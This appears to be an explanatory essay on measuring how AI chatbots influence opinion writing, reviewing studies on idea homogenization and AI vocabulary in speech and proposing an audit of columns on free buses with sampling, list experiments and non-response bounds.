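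*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that Moon and colleagues compared American college admissions essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used a wider range of words, but their ideas were less varied and their themes were more alike. An auditor who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays had become more diverse.

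Whether AI narrows debate depends on how people use it. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after they received questions from a model, while a model's suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one task but not in another. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups without a bot raised 14.7 distinct arguments on average, and adding a bot that contributed missing arguments increased the number by roughly 10 percent. Groups also raised more arguments when they knew that the bot was an AI. A disclosure that a columnist "used AI" would not show whether she got questions or a thesis from it, though these could have opposite effects on the debate.

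Individual writers have little reason to keep the range of ideas from narrowing. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) notes that AI ideas are attractive to the average writer, so people may keep using them even when they know that doing so hurts the group. It suggests limiting contact between subgroups early on so that they don't all settle on the same answer. An opinion editor could do something similar by asking columnists to write down their argument before they consult a chatbot.

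Such influences also shaped public debate before chatbots. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* pooled the answers of people who had listed possible uses for an object. In larger pools, people who had not used Google collectively came up with more distinct uses than people who had. An auditor can use columns from 2021 to see what writers argued before ChatGPT, but some of those writers had probably read the same first page of search results.

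### AI vocabulary in human speech

Unscripted speech is useful evidence because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found early signs of AI-style vocabulary in conference talks, but speakers may have scripted those talks with AI. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 737,083 hours of podcasts, which they screened for spontaneous conversation.

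To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, they compared each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often with a mixture of other words whose use had followed the same path before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. By early 2026, it appeared in 15 percent fewer than predicted. People had learned to associate the word with AI, and newer models used it less. Such words are therefore as unreliable a guide over time in speech as in writing.

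In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues had a chatbot use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", during a picture game. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

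Two other studies suggest a more modest effect. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, examined 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts. AI-associated words became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no significant change. However, some AI-associated words, including "crucial", became rarer. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found that ChatGPT users adapt their style to it about as much as they would to another person. Because ChatGPT talks to hundreds of millions of people, far more than any person does, its total influence could still be large.

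The speech studies are only indirect evidence about ideas, because someone can start saying "delve" without adopting a chatbot's opinions. But they show that people can pick something up from AI without noticing and then repeat it where no detector would find it.

### An audit that could work

To study the debate about free buses, the auditor would list every opinion piece on the subject published in one country over a year. She would then draw 1,000 at random, giving widely read pieces a higher chance of selection. She should not start from disclosures or detector flags, because the pieces she most needs may have neither.

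Two people who didn't know how each piece had been written would then list its main claims. An AI model would be faster but could introduce its own errors. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write arguments for given positions and then identify those positions from its own text. With default settings, none recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time. Moderate views often came out as strong ones, and GPT-5.4 preserved a plain "agree" only 15 percent of the time.

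Next, the auditor would ask the writers for their chat logs and drafts. Few would give these to a government or a rival newspaper, so an independent body such as a university should hold them. It would search only for material on the column's subject, remove anything that could identify a confidential source, and publish totals without names. Some of the logs behind government briefings might be available under freedom of information law, as Peter Kyle's were.

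Interviews would fill some gaps in the records. The auditor could replay a writing session and pause it where an argument first appears, as Bhat and colleagues did. A writer might then remember that she had already heard the argument from a transit researcher, which no log would show.

Writers who refuse to hand over records might still answer an indirect question. In a list experiment, half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "a chatbot suggested the central argument of my latest column". Each writer reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20 percent of the writers took their argument from a chatbot, and none has had to admit it. The method needs many people, because even with 500 writers in each half, and answers that typically vary by one statement, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points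 either way.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used a more precise version with two lists to ask survey participants about AI. Its statement covered any use of AI to help complete a study on the platform, at any time and whether or not the study allowed it. The auditor's statement should be narrower, naming a particular column and kind of help.

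AI developers hold records that writers don't have. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how companies configure their chatbots, how often they change the settings, or what the combined effects are. The auditor could ask each major chatbot the same question about free buses several hundred times and count the arguments it gives. But she would need the company's help to find out what a chatbot was telling people last January. Under a protected arrangement, the company could give her the dates of setting changes and counts of common arguments without sharing anyone's private conversations.

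Finally, she needs to know what writers would have argued without AI. Otherwise she would overstate its influence, because some writers would have thought of the same argument anyway. She could randomly assign volunteer columnists to plan a piece with or without a chatbot and compare the claims they make. In the loneliness example, 31 percent of people wrote about the topic after seeing a suggestion, but 10 percent would have done so without one, which is about a third of those who wrote about it.

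Natural experiments take fewer resources but are harder to interpret. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that a new AI writing tool on Change.org changed the text of petitions but not their outcomes, so AI wording alone is poor evidence of influence. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) analysed millions of Reddit comments and concluded that ChatGPT's release had made political discussion more polarised. The study could detect a change without any disclosure of AI use, but ChatGPT came out in the same month as the 2022 American midterm elections, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

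### Estimating what the audit would miss

Refusals would probably cause the largest error. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 writers cooperate, and 72 of them (12 percent) turn out to have taken their central argument from a chatbot. If *r* is the share who cooperate and *q* is the share of those who used a chatbot's argument, the true figure for all 1,000 lies between:

r × q and r × q + (1 − r)

The lower limit, 7.2 percent, assumes that nobody who refused had used a chatbot's argument, and the upper limit, 47.2 percent, assumes that all of them had. By comparison, chance variation among the 600 would add or subtract less than three points, so the auditor should spend her money on persuading more writers to cooperate before she enlarges the sample.

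She could narrow the range by running an idea detector on all the columns. If it flagged the refusers' columns twice as often as the others, she could reasonably guess 24 percent for the refusers and about 17 percent overall. This assumes the detector works equally well on both groups.

The audit would also miss second-hand ideas, such as an argument a columnist took from a think-tank report whose author got it from a chatbot. The auditor could pick 100 of the apparently human arguments at random and trace each to its immediate source. If ten led to a chatbot, the share among cooperating writers would rise from 12 percent to about 21 percent. Even this corrected figure would be a minimum, because some arguments will have passed through several people.

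An audit of opinion pages can't measure what people learn about free buses directly from chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that AI also writes a growing share of social media posts. Private chats have no byline or editor, so the auditor would need voter surveys or totals from developers to estimate their effect.

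### Does incomplete attribution still help?

Attribution can help correct a particular mistake even when it is useless for measuring AI's total influence. If a chatbot invents a ridership figure and a columnist repeats it, a record of the model and version lets her editor look for the figure in other columns that used the same model, much as food companies use batch numbers to recall a product. The byline then shows who has to correct each column. This works even if some writers don't disclose their use of AI.

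Spotting reliance on one model requires more disclosure, but not complete disclosure. Suppose thirty columnists take the same argument from the same chatbot, and each has a 5 percent chance of saying so. An editor would need at least two disclosures to notice the connection, and has about a 45 percent chance of getting them. If each columnist had a 40 percent chance of disclosing, the editor would be nearly certain to get at least two. The disclosures would have to name both the model and the argument.

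The case against attribution is that people will use it for purposes it can't serve. A newspaper group could cite a disclosure rate of 0.45 percent as proof that AI barely influences its pages. Readers might assume every column without a notice is the writer's own thinking. Regulators might investigate outlet A and leave outlet B alone.

Better enforcement would not remove this danger, because writers can be honestly mistaken about how AI has affected their writing. Many participants in the experiments on writing assistants did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, and would have denied it in good faith on a form. Disclosure therefore works best for an argument that a writer knowingly took from a chatbot, and worst for a gradual change in which topics seem worth writing about.

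That is a good reason to distrust totals based on disclosures, but disclosures are still worth asking for because an editor who is correcting an error needs to know about only one column. A press council could prevent much of the false assurance by publishing an independent estimate beside every disclosure count: "0.45 percent of articles disclosed AI use, and we estimate that 9 percent used it."
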